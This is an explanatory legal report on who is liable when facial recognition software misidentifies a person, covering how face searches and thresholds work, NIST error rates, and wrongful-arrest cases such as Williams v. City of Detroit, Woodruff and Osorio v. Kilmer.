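# Developer and deployer liability when AI misidentifies a person

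## How a face search works and who can be held liable for its errors

Facial recognition software compares photographs of faces and measures how alike they are. Police forces use it to identify strangers in security footage, and shops use it to spot people they have banned. Sometimes the software matches a person to someone else's face, an error known as misidentification, and police arrest someone who had nothing to do with the crime. Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for the resulting harm, such as months in jail or a lost job. Several organisations may have contributed to one such arrest. A developer wrote the matching algorithm, an integrator built it into a product that it sold or licensed, and a deployer, such as a police force or a shop, used the product on people. Courts have begun to decide which of them is liable.

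Few cases are publicly known. By about April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted fourteen people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition result. The earliest on their list is Nijeer Parks, arrested by police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, in February 2019, and the latest is Beau Burgess, arrested by police in Orlando, Florida, in August 2025. Detroit police made three of the arrests. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) gives a similar figure of over a dozen.

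The ACLU's count of fourteen is a minimum, because it omits at least one claimant, Osorio, who has sued officers and their city. Cases also surface late, because an arrested person may not learn for years that software played a part. Police detained Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the list, in June 2021.

### From photograph to warrant

Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over a fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone walked into bank branches in three Maryland counties, posed as account holders and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank took a still of the culprit from the security footage. A picture like this, of an unknown person, is called a probe image when someone feeds it into a face search.

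The software first converts the probe image, a photo of the unknown person, into a template, a set of numbers that encodes the face. The database, or gallery, already holds templates made from many other photographs, usually with names attached. In a one-to-many search, the software compares the probe with the gallery to find who the person might be. (Unlocking a phone takes only a one-to-one comparison with the owner's face.) Each comparison produces a similarity score, the software's rating of how alike the two faces are. The simplest design makes one comparison per gallery entry and sorts the scores. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, describes other designs. Some developers adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, and some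 use an index to avoid most of the comparisons.

If the operator sets a score threshold, the software returns only the faces that score at or above it. Without one, it returns a candidate list of fixed length, such as the eight highest-scoring faces, however low their scores. NIST notes that police have historically searched without a threshold. If the culprit is not in the gallery, such a search still returns a full list of the wrong people.

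A human reviewer then looks through the candidates and picks one, or none. False matches come mainly from real anatomical likeness, according to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's summary page on its tests, so the reviewer is looking at the people in the gallery who most resemble the culprit. This makes the review a weaker check than it sounds, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may be responding to the same resemblance.

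In Williams's case, the bank's investigator sent the picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and sent back her name and photograph. Detectives compared the two pictures, thought they looked alike and did no further checks. Yu and Wessler point out that her social media posts from the period were tagged with locations in Oklahoma, and that one fraudulent cheque named a payee whom nobody investigated.

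In other cases, police put the candidate in a photo lineup, a set of pictures from which a witness tries to pick the culprit. The candidate is included because they resemble the culprit, and the other people pictured may look less like the culprit, so a witness who picks the candidate confirms very little. By the ACLU's count, such lineups led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

In the last step, a detective applies for a warrant by setting out the evidence in a sworn statement. A judge then decides whether it amounts to probable cause, which US law requires for an arrest or a warrant. Roughly, this means that the facts must give a reasonable person grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The judge depends on what the detective chose to write. Yu and Wessler accuse the Maryland police of concealing from the court that they had relied on facial recognition. McConvey (2026),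 in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, criticises Florida officers for treating candidates as probable cause in themselves, when a candidate is only a lead for independent investigation.

### What a match is worth

Suppose a gallery holds 1,000,000 faces, and the threshold is set so that the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A search makes a million comparisons, so on average it returns 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 innocent people. Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery, and that the software finds such a person 90% of the time. On average, 0.9 of the 10.9 matches are then correct, or about 8%.

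The result moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Faces in gallery | False-match chance per comparison | Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Chance of finding a culprit who is there | Expected innocent matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 90% | 10 | 4% |
| 12,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 90% | 120 | 0.7% |
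| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100% | 80% | 0.1 | 89% |

The row with a 50% chance is probably closest to police work, since a detective with a blurry still seldom knows whether the culprit is in the gallery. The bottom row uses a stricter threshold, which lets through far fewer innocent people but also misses more culprits. All the figures are illustrative, and they treat the comparisons as independent, which NIST warns is wrong for some algorithms. Still, they make it easier to believe the Detroit police chief's estimate, recounted in the law review note *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), that the city's system misidentified suspects in 96% of cases.

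The same arithmetic applies to the "93% match" that a detective may see on a screen. The number is the score for that pair of photographs on a scale the developer chose, and it ranks the candidate against others in the same search. It does not mean a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person, and NIST states that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match. Scales differ by developer (some run from 0 to 1, others from 300 to 10,000) and often by software version. Where the developer adjusts scores to the gallery, the same two photographs can score differently in two databases. Converting 93 to a probability requires knowing how often photographs of different people reach 93 with that version, how many faces the search covered and how likely the culprit was to be among them. If 93 were the 1-in-100,000 level in the example, the probability that a match at that level was correct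 would be about 8%.

### Error rates in the government's tests

The accuracy figures companies advertise are mostly miss rates. A miss, or false negative, is a search that fails to return a person who is in the gallery. NEC's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.15% in one of NIST's one-to-many tests (ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). A year earlier, Idemia had a correct match rate of 99.88% in a test with 12 million mugshots (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it now ranked first in the 12-million test, and that it had cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

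These remarkable numbers mean that the software nearly always finds a culprit who is in the gallery. An innocent person's complaint, however, is about false positives. NIST measures these by searching for people known to be absent from the gallery and counting the searches that return anyone at or above the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold largely determines the false positive rate, and raising the threshold lowers that rate but causes more misses. A police search without a threshold always returns candidates, so its false positive rate is 100%, however good the algorithm.

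Accuracy also depends on the photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Security footage is harder to match. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers on video. At a self-boarding gate, the best algorithm of 2015 missed 9% of people and the best of 2024 missed nobody. Over the same period, the miss rate fell from 35% to 5% in a concourse. In broadcast footage, where people often turn their heads away from the camera, it fell from 62% to 20%, with a gallery of only 935. Recognition worked at 300 metres but was much less accurate from 650 metres.

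A poor picture mainly raises the miss rate, and its effect on false positives varies by algorithm. In a search without a threshold, misses also put innocent people at risk. Such a search returns candidates however weak the matches are, so if the picture is too poor for the software to list the real culprit, the list contains only lookalikes.

Differences between groups of people are largest for false positives, and they appear with good photographs. NIST uses country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. For one algorithm, it found a false positive rate about 200 times higher for women born in East Asia than for women born in Eastern Europe. It also found a rate 19 times higher for West African women than for East European women. Another algorithm kept every group within three times the East European women's rate. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women,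 which gave the East Asian women more chances of a false match, but this explains a factor of only three or four in the 200-fold gap. The gallery held fewer West African women than East European women, so the number of women in each group cannot explain the West African women's higher rate.

Age also affects the rate of false matches. At one setting, an algorithm from the developer Innovatrics wrongly matched photographs of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and photographs of two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. According to NIST, one cause can be that the developer trained the algorithm on few photographs of a group.

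The practical advice in the slides may be the part that is useful to a court. Deployers often take their threshold from the developer or supplier, who may have calibrated it on a population unlike the one the police will search. NIST recommends outside tests before use, tests of the working system, and a threshold that suits the group with the highest false positive rate. A lawyer can ask whether the developer, supplier or deployer should have taken each of these precautions.

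### The chain from developer to officer

Besides the developer, the integrator and the deployer, a search needs a database owner, which holds the gallery and may be the police force itself. Jones describes agencies that search mugshot and driver's licence databases, and others that use systems that search social media and the open internet. The last role is the user, the officer or shop worker who reads the result and acts on it. One organisation often fills several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found the same overlap across the AI industry, where OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot.

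Most of the legal difficulty starts with the uneven spread of knowledge along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. The organisation that uses the system knows how it is used but not its limits and failure modes. The firms in between adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on any one of them would make it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control.

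Williams's arrest is an extreme example. The investigator told the first county's police only that someone had identified her with facial recognition software, and told police in the other two counties that someone had "recognized" her. All three forces acted on a search that none of them had run. The ACLU's account does not identify the software, the database or the person who ran the search. A claimant in that position cannot yet name a developer to sue.

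The kind of product the developer sells also matters. A dedicated face-search product is built to find people in a gallery, and a company that sells one to police knows what they will do with the results. Almost any customer can use a general recognition service, such as the one Amazon Web Services sells, whether to sort holiday pictures or to look for a suspect. The customer typically supplies the gallery and chooses the threshold, so the seller knows less about each use and has a better argument that the error was the customer's.

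A foundation model is trained for many uses, and others adapt it or build it into their own products. When asked who somebody is, it can answer with a name without using a gallery, match score or candidate list, so there may be no record of how close the match was. Faults are also harder to trace. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and AI components to a blended soup. Once an integrator has trained a foundation model further on its own data, nobody can easily tell which contribution produced a given behaviour. The developer can also change the underlying model later in ways the integrator may be unable to undo.

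### What a claimant must prove

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person or company would have done, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The evidence against a developer would be test results, recommended thresholds, contracts and warnings. Reed and colleagues note that liability for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the defendant took. They also cite the legal scholar A. D. Selbst, who has proposed that many AI errors are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. That is a serious obstacle for claims about foundation models, but a weak defence for a face search, because anyone who knows the size of the gallery and the false-match rate can estimate the number of wrong matches in advance.

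Product liability holds a maker or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of fault. The claimant must prove that the item was a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant, and that the defect caused the harm. The defect may be in the design, in how a single item was made, or in missing or inadequate warnings. The first requirement is a problem for software claims because courts disagree on whether code or an online service is a product. The doctrine also developed around physical injury and property damage, so it applies less clearly to wrongful imprisonment.

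The claimant must also identify the defect. Yu and Wessler write that the technology is designed to find similar faces, most or all of them belonging to the wrong people. They mean this as a criticism, but a developer could use it as a defence by arguing that the search worked as designed. The claimant's better course is to point to a safer design that was available, such as a threshold that officers cannot switch off. A developer whose algorithm is built into somebody else's product has a further defence in the component-part rule, under which the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable for the finished product unless it was substantially involved in integrating the part into that product.

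Section 1983, a US federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Someone who sues over a wrongful arrest must prove that an officer arrested them, or caused the arrest, without probable cause. Carelessness alone is not enough. If a judge signed a warrant, the claimant usually has to show that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge on a point that mattered to the decision. Officers can also plead qualified immunity, a defence that protects them unless they violated clearly established law. Cities have no such immunity, but a city is liable only if its own policy, custom or deliberate failure to train caused the violation, so one officer's mistake does not make it liable. A software company normally falls outside the statute because it does not exercise the state's authority.

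Every one of these claims requires causation, which has two parts. The harm would not have happened but for the defendant's act, and the link between the two must be close enough for the law to count it. The but-for part is often easy in these cases: without the search, the detective would never have heard of a grandmother in Oklahoma. Developers will fight over the closeness of the link. Their argument is that the detective's decision was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal connection between an earlier fault and the harm. (If the link holds for several defendants at once, separate rules decide how they split the damages.)

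However, a later act does not usually break the chain of causation if the likelihood of that act is what made the earlier conduct risky. After fourteen known wrongful arrests, an officer trusting a match too much is not a freak event, and each new arrest weakens the argument that it was unforeseeable. Many police policies and official disclaimers warn that a facial recognition result is not sufficient grounds for an arrest. A developer that supplies such a warning can cite it as a precaution, but a claimant can cite it as evidence that the developer knew officers were likely to make arrests on a match alone.

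## Williams v. City of Detroit: a chain of suppliers, but only the police were sued

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft that another man had committed. The ACLU, which represented him, says on its case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that this was the first wrongful arrest from a false face match to become public. His lawsuit required the police to hand over records and testify under oath. Those records trace the misidentification through two developers, an integrator, two other government agencies, a shop and its security contractor, none of which he sued.

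### The theft, the search and the arrest

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap walked into a Shinola shop in Detroit and stole five watches within two minutes. They were worth $3,800, according to Hour Detroit's *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology*. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the ACLU filed for Williams, the cameras caught the thief's face only from above, at a distance and in the shadow of the cap, but a salesperson had talked to him for about 25 seconds in good light. The complaint also states that Shinola's security firm gave the police the footage, and that Detroit detectives did nothing with it for five months.

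In March 2019 a detective asked for a facial recognition search on a still from the video. The force's intelligence unit forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police, whose analyst sent back one name, Williams, from a match with the photograph on his expired driving licence.

Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over the case in May. He tried to show a photo lineup to the shop's staff, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court. On 30 July he and a colleague showed the lineup to a loss-prevention contractor for Shinola who had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the video. The colleague had told her that facial recognition had already found a match, and she had brought a still from the video to compare with the six photographs. She picked Williams. An eyewitness's memory can add something to a face search, but the contractor made the same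 comparison as the software, from the same poor footage.

Bussa requested a warrant based on the match and the lineup. A prosecutor approved the request, and a magistrate issued the warrant in late August. On 9 January 2020, officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway while his wife and two small daughters watched. He spent about 30 hours in custody, including a night on bare concrete. When investigators showed him the still, he held it next to his face and told them it was not him. They saw that he was right but had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

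### Who supplied what

The state police ran the search on software from DataWorks Plus, an integrator whose product runs other companies' algorithms. DataWorks recommended two of them, from the developers Rank One Computing and NEC, and the state police used both. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search from depositions (interviews under oath before trial).

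| Organisation | Contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shinola | Security video | Three stills, all of low quality |
| Mackinac Partners, Shinola's contractor | The person who viewed the lineup | She picked Williams |
| Michigan State Police | About 49 million photographs, the search and the analyst | The analyst chose Williams as the lead |
| DataWorks Plus | Software that ran the two algorithms | Two candidate lists |
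| Rank One Computing | Matching algorithm | 243 candidates, with Williams ninth |
| NEC | Matching algorithm | 243 candidates, without Williams |
| FBI | A separate search | No candidates |
| Detroit police | Search request, lineup, warrant request and arrest | The only organisation Williams sued |

The 49 million photographs came from current and expired driving licences, state identity cards, arrests and some prison records. Williams had never been convicted of a crime, but he was in the gallery because he had a driving licence.

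### What the evidence showed

Williams's lawyers had to fight for much of this material. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Williams v. City of Detroit* records that a magistrate judge ordered the defendants to produce documents in June 2022. A year later, the lawyers asked the court to penalise the city, partly for sending an unprepared witness to testify.

The state police analyst rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that the head shape, hairline, ears, eyebrows, chin and neck, among other features, were hidden or obstructed. The analyst still found several features consistent with Williams. A supervisor approved the analyst's choice four minutes after receiving it, and nobody in Detroit's intelligence unit compared the probe image with the photo of Williams.

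Calling the search result a "match" overstated the evidence. Each algorithm returned either 243 candidates or none, so nearly all of the 486 entries would have been wrong even if the search had found the thief. Rank One's algorithm rated eight other photographs as closer to the thief than the one on Williams's expired licence. His current licence photograph was in the same database, but the search did not return it. The report sent to the Detroit police left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and the police did not ask for them.

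Detroit police bought DataWorks software for $1 million in 2017 and had no policy for using it for two years, according to Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down*. Williams's lawyers alleged that the force gave new detectives no formal training between at least 2017 and 2020, and that the sergeant who approved Bussa's warrant request worked in timekeeping and had never investigated a crime. In September 2019 the force limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions. It did not review existing warrants, so almost four months later officers arrested Williams on a warrant based on a search that the new policy would have forbidden.

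Bussa's warrant request did the most harm to his defence. He wrote that facial recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams and that the contractor had picked him from a lineup. By the lawyers' account, he did not tell the magistrate that:

- the contractor had never seen the thief in person and already knew about the match;
- the probe image was dark and blurred, and the matching photograph came from an expired licence;
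- he had tried and failed to show the lineup to people who were in the shop;
- police had a number plate from other thefts that he attributed to the same man, and it had no link to Williams.

No jury weighed these allegations, but city officials had conceded the central ones at a public meeting in July 2020. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the city's chief lawyer spoke of "conceding liability".

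### Why the suppliers were not defendants

Williams's main claims, under Section 1983, were that Bussa had misled the magistrate and that the city's poor policies and training had caused the arrest. He also claimed racial discrimination under Michigan's civil rights statute. He sued the police chief only in his official capacity, which amounts to suing the city.

The complaint does not explain why Williams did not sue the suppliers, but most of the reason is legal. Section 1983 does not normally reach software companies, so Williams would have had to show that DataWorks, Rank One and NEC acted jointly with the officers in the arrest. The state police did have the state's authority, which the statute requires, but the US Supreme Court had held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that claimants cannot sue a state agency for damages under the statute. Williams could have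 sued the analyst personally, but the analyst had not misled a magistrate. The report to Detroit carried a warning, in bold capitals, that it was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause.

Other claims were available under state law, but each faced an obstacle. Michigan protects government employees from negligence suits unless they were grossly negligent and were the most direct cause of the harm, and Bussa's decisions were a more direct cause than the analyst's. Shinola and its contractor gave the police poor information, but as far as the evidence shows, they did so honestly. People who do that are generally not liable for an arrest the police decided to make.

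A product claim against DataWorks or the developers would have required a defect. Failure to warn was an unpromising theory because Bussa sought the arrest despite having a prominent warning. DataWorks had also told Detroit in its bid for the contract that some images might be "unsearchable" without corrections for angle and lighting. Under Michigan law, a maker need not warn a sophisticated user, roughly a customer who should already know the hazard, and a police force with its own face-search unit might count as one.

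A design claim was more promising. Williams could have argued that the software should have rejected such a poor image, or returned nothing when no score was high. The FBI's search for the same suspect returned nothing, which suggests that a system can return no candidates, although the FBI was searching a different collection of photographs. NEC's list left Williams out, but this would have helped him less than it seems to, because the list included 243 other candidates. Switching algorithms would mostly have moved the risk to someone else.

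Williams would also have had to establish who chose the fixed list of 243. If the state police had set it, DataWorks could have blamed its customer, and Rank One could have blamed both by arguing that it had supplied only a component. The suppliers could also have blamed misuse. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reported in 2020 that companies selling these systems often cite research showing that the systems can be accurate when used properly under ideal conditions. In Michigan a maker is not liable for misuse of its product unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability would have been harder to prove in 2019, before any case like this had become public, than it is now.

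Finally, the claimant has to prove causation. An analyst passed over eight closer candidates to choose Williams, and a detective then withheld what he knew from a magistrate. Any company would have argued that those acts were superseding causes, but they were the core of the claim against the city and Bussa. A successful claimant can also recover lawyers' fees in a Section 1983 suit, and Williams wanted a court order changing how Detroit police used the technology, which only the city could carry out.

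### The 2024 settlement and the audit

The two sides settled before the judge ruled on whether the arrest was lawful. Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*), and the city council approved the payment in May 2024 (MIRS, *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*). The lawyers blacked out the financial terms in the copy of the settlement agreement filed with the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), dated 28 June. The city admitted no liability.

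Most of the agreement concerns police procedure:

- **Arrests.** Officers may not arrest anyone, or request a warrant, on a facial recognition lead alone or on a lead plus a lineup. They need further independent and reliable evidence.
- **Lineups.** A lead alone does not justify a lineup. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
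- **Disclosure.** The lead report must go with any warrant request. It must show the probe image, list whatever makes it unreliable, give the date of the matching photograph and state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database.
- **Training.** Detectives must learn how the searches work, including that studies have found them less accurate for people with darker skin.

The disclosure rule addresses the facts of Williams's case, since a magistrate would now learn that the photograph was old and that newer ones existed. But the required disclosures do not include the similarity score or the candidate's rank, so a magistrate would not learn that a suspect had ranked ninth. The agreement also requires nothing of the software's suppliers. The court can enforce it for four years, until June 2028, and during that time the police may not propose changes that weaken the new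 protections.

The agreement also required an audit, within 180 days, of every arrest or warrant that had followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Where auditors found no independent evidence, the police had to notify the prosecutor, but they did not have to tell the person arrested or publish the results. A police spokesperson later told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that the audit was complete but could not immediately summarise its findings, which do not appear to be public. Anyone with a possible claim from those years therefore still depends on a prosecutor deciding to tell them. Deadline Detroit reported that the number of searches fell to 28 in 2024.

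### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

Bussa had also investigated Michael Oliver, whom police arrested on 31 July 2019, the day after the Williams lineup. In May, someone had reached into a teacher's car and snatched the phone he was using to film a crowd of students. According to the *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021) by Oliver's lawyers, Robinson and Associates, the teacher told police that he recognised the thief as a former student, possibly called Terry, and named a current student who had been standing beside the thief. Bussa followed up neither lead. He had a face search run on a still that cut off the top of the thief's head, and the search pointed to Oliver, whose arms, unlike the thief's, were heavily tattooed. The teacher then picked Oliver from a lineup.

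Oliver's claim was harder than Williams's because the teacher had actually seen the thief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* records that the city and Bussa asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They argued that an eyewitness identification was enough for probable cause and that a state court had already ruled against Oliver on that question. They withdrew the request in March 2024 while settlement talks continued. Oliver received $110,000 for more than two days in custody, and the court dismissed the case that August without ruling on those arguments. By then, his lawyers had obtained an agreed order for the search scores and candidates, which shows that a claimant can get such records from a police force without suing the software company.

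Porcha Woodruff did get a ruling, and she lost. In January 2023 a man carjacked a driver in Detroit, apparently with help from a woman who had spent several hours with the driver. A face recognition search of gas station video returned 73 candidates. An examiner chose Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager agreed. The victim then picked her from a lineup that used an eight-year-old mugshot of her. When police brought her in on 16 February, the detective saw at once that she was the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Police still held her until that evening, and she went to hospital with contractions. Prosecutors dropped the case in March.

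In her *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that because a magistrate had signed the warrant, Woodruff had to show that the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the court on a material point. Woodruff's lawyer pointed to three omissions: the age of the mugshot, a tattoo listed in her criminal record, and her pregnancy. Levy found no evidence that the detective had known the mugshot's age or about the pregnancy when applying for the warrant. Leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent, she wrote, but it was neither reckless nor material, since the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view. Levy also rejected the argument that the detective should have investigated further, because officers who know of no evidence of innocence have no duty to look for it.

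Judge Levy did not decide whether a face search can taint the lineup that follows it, the question that matters most for other cases. The ACLU, an outside party offering its legal views as a friend of the court, had argued that it can. Woodruff's lawyer told the court that Woodruff was not adopting the argument, so Levy could not rule on it, though she called the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling. She added in a footnote that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because no earlier case had put officers on notice.

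By then, Detroit had banned warrants based only on a lead and a lineup. The ban would help the next person in Woodruff's position less than it might seem, because an officer who breaks a police policy does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Woodruff's lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that she planned to appeal and that the city had offered to settle before the ruling.

Woodruff and the city had agreed in November 2024 to drop the city from the case, so when the detective won, no defendant remained to compensate Woodruff. The detective won because of what she did not know when she applied for the warrant. A claim that the software was defective would not have depended on the detective's knowledge, but Woodruff would have had to show that the defect caused her arrest despite the decisions of the victim, the prosecutor, the magistrate and the three people who reviewed the match.

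## Osorio, Killinger, Dillon and Lipps: claims against officers and their cities

Porcha Woodruff lost her case in Detroit because her detective did not know the facts that would have cleared her. Alain Vizcay Osorio's case in Kentucky, which is in the same federal appeals circuit, depends on how the detective got Osorio's name, which the detective must have known. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he also refused, for now, to grant the detective qualified immunity.

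Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, concluded from a facial recognition match that Osorio had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque, and Osorio was jailed on a warrant. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank at the time. He is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In a Section 1983 case, malicious prosecution means that an official helped to bring a criminal case without probable cause and the claimant lost his liberty as a result.

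### A match with nothing behind it

Meredith wrote that the Constitution does not allow arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The word "uncorroborated" is important because probable cause is a lower bar than many people expect, and an officer can meet it and still arrest the wrong person. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men, none of whom would admit to owning the drugs, and the US Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of them. The Court declined to express probable cause as a percentage and thought the three men might have been in business together, so the case does not quite mean that one chance in three is enough.

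A bare match can fall far below that. In the earlier example of a million-face gallery, about 8% of matches were correct. When a search returns a fixed list of 243 candidates, as the Michigan searches did, at most one of them (0.4%) is the culprit. A good reviewer improves those odds by discarding obvious mistakes, but nobody can tell from the match itself by how much.

Corroboration means evidence that does not come from the face, such as a phone that was near the bank, a number plate, a fingerprint or a payment into the suspect's account. Courts have long looked for similar corroboration of anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop had a gun. Officers searched him and found the gun, but the Supreme Court held the search unlawful because the tip gave them no way to check the caller's knowledge.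 A face match has the same weakness when the officer cannot say how often the software is wrong.

### What the judge who signed the warrant did not know

A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it. The exception comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a criminal case whose rule courts also apply in civil suits. If an officer knowingly or recklessly misstated or left out facts, the court removes the false statements from the application, adds the missing facts and decides whether the corrected version still shows probable cause. If it does, the errors were immaterial and the officer wins.

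Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got his warrant had he "painted a full picture of how he arrived at the conclusion". This gives Osorio a stronger argument than Woodruff had, because an officer cannot plausibly be ignorant of his own method. Kilmer may still say he left the method out innocently, because he thought the match reliable or thought judges did not need such detail, and Osorio will have to prove a more culpable state of mind.

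Osorio also alleges that Kilmer "failed to completely and adequately investigate" who he was. That allegation would probably not be enough on its own, because it describes carelessness and Judge Levy had rejected a similar argument from Woodruff. The claim depends mainly on the omission.

Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The argument has some force. Officers are entitled to fair notice, the Supreme Court has often told lower courts to look for earlier cases with similar facts, and no body of appeal rulings on face searches existed when Kilmer applied. The reply is that the relevant rules are much older than the software. Officers have known for decades that they need evidence against the particular person they arrest and that they must not mislead the judge. Levy's remark that Woodruff's detective would probably have had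 immunity is consistent with this, because the victim in that case had picked Woodruff from a lineup and the unsettled question was whether the face search had spoiled the lineup. On Osorio's account, Kilmer had only the match.

The ruling rests on Osorio's account, because a judge deciding a request to dismiss assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone or misled anyone. Both sides can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, after which Kilmer can ask for summary judgment, as Woodruff's detective successfully did. If the records show that a bank employee recognised Osorio, or that Kilmer had another link between Osorio and the cheque, the premise of the ruling would no longer hold. Kilmer may also appeal against the refusal of immunity without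 waiting for a trial. An appeal would matter more to other claimants than the ruling, since a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges and does little to make a point of law clearly established.

Florence's own rules may help Osorio prove recklessness. According to his complaint, the department treats face recognition as a source of leads that cannot establish a suspect's identity on its own. Breaking a police policy does not in itself violate the Constitution, but a detective who had been told that a match was only a lead will find it harder to claim he thought it was proof. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025), an association of local governments, publishes a template face recognition policy under which a proven breach can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. A police force cannot use this clause to block a federal lawsuit, but it shows that the drafters had the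 possibility of one in mind.

### Killinger and the liability of a city

No judge reviewed the evidence against Jason Killinger before his arrest. The Peppermill, a casino in Reno, Nevada, was using live facial recognition, which compares people on camera with a list of faces as they walk past. The system matched Killinger with a man the casino had banned, and Reno police arrested him although he was carrying identity documents. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free people wrongly convicted of crimes, began supporting his lawsuit in September 2026.

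Live screening produces false alarms for a different reason than a police search does. Even if the list of banned people is short, the system compares every visitor with everyone on it. Suppose that 10,000 people visit in a day, the list has 1,000 names and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The system would make ten million comparisons and produce about ten false alerts. If it also correctly flagged two banned visitors, two of the twelve alerts, or 17%, would be right. These figures are hypothetical, and a casino can reduce false alerts by setting a stricter threshold. An officer called to the floor does not know the threshold, the length of the list or the number of false alerts that week, but he can see that the man who was flagged has a driving licence in another name.

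When an officer arrests someone without a warrant, the test is whether a reasonable officer who knew the same facts would have thought there was probable cause. The person's identity documents count, and so does the possibility that they were forged or borrowed, which an officer would naturally suspect of someone evading a ban. However, a licence is easy to check, because the officer can call in the number and compare the photograph on file with the person in front of him.

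By October 2026 the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). This is because the Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is liable only for its own policies and customs, not for whatever its staff do wrong at work, as an ordinary employer would be. A decision by an official with final authority on the subject also counts as the city's policy.

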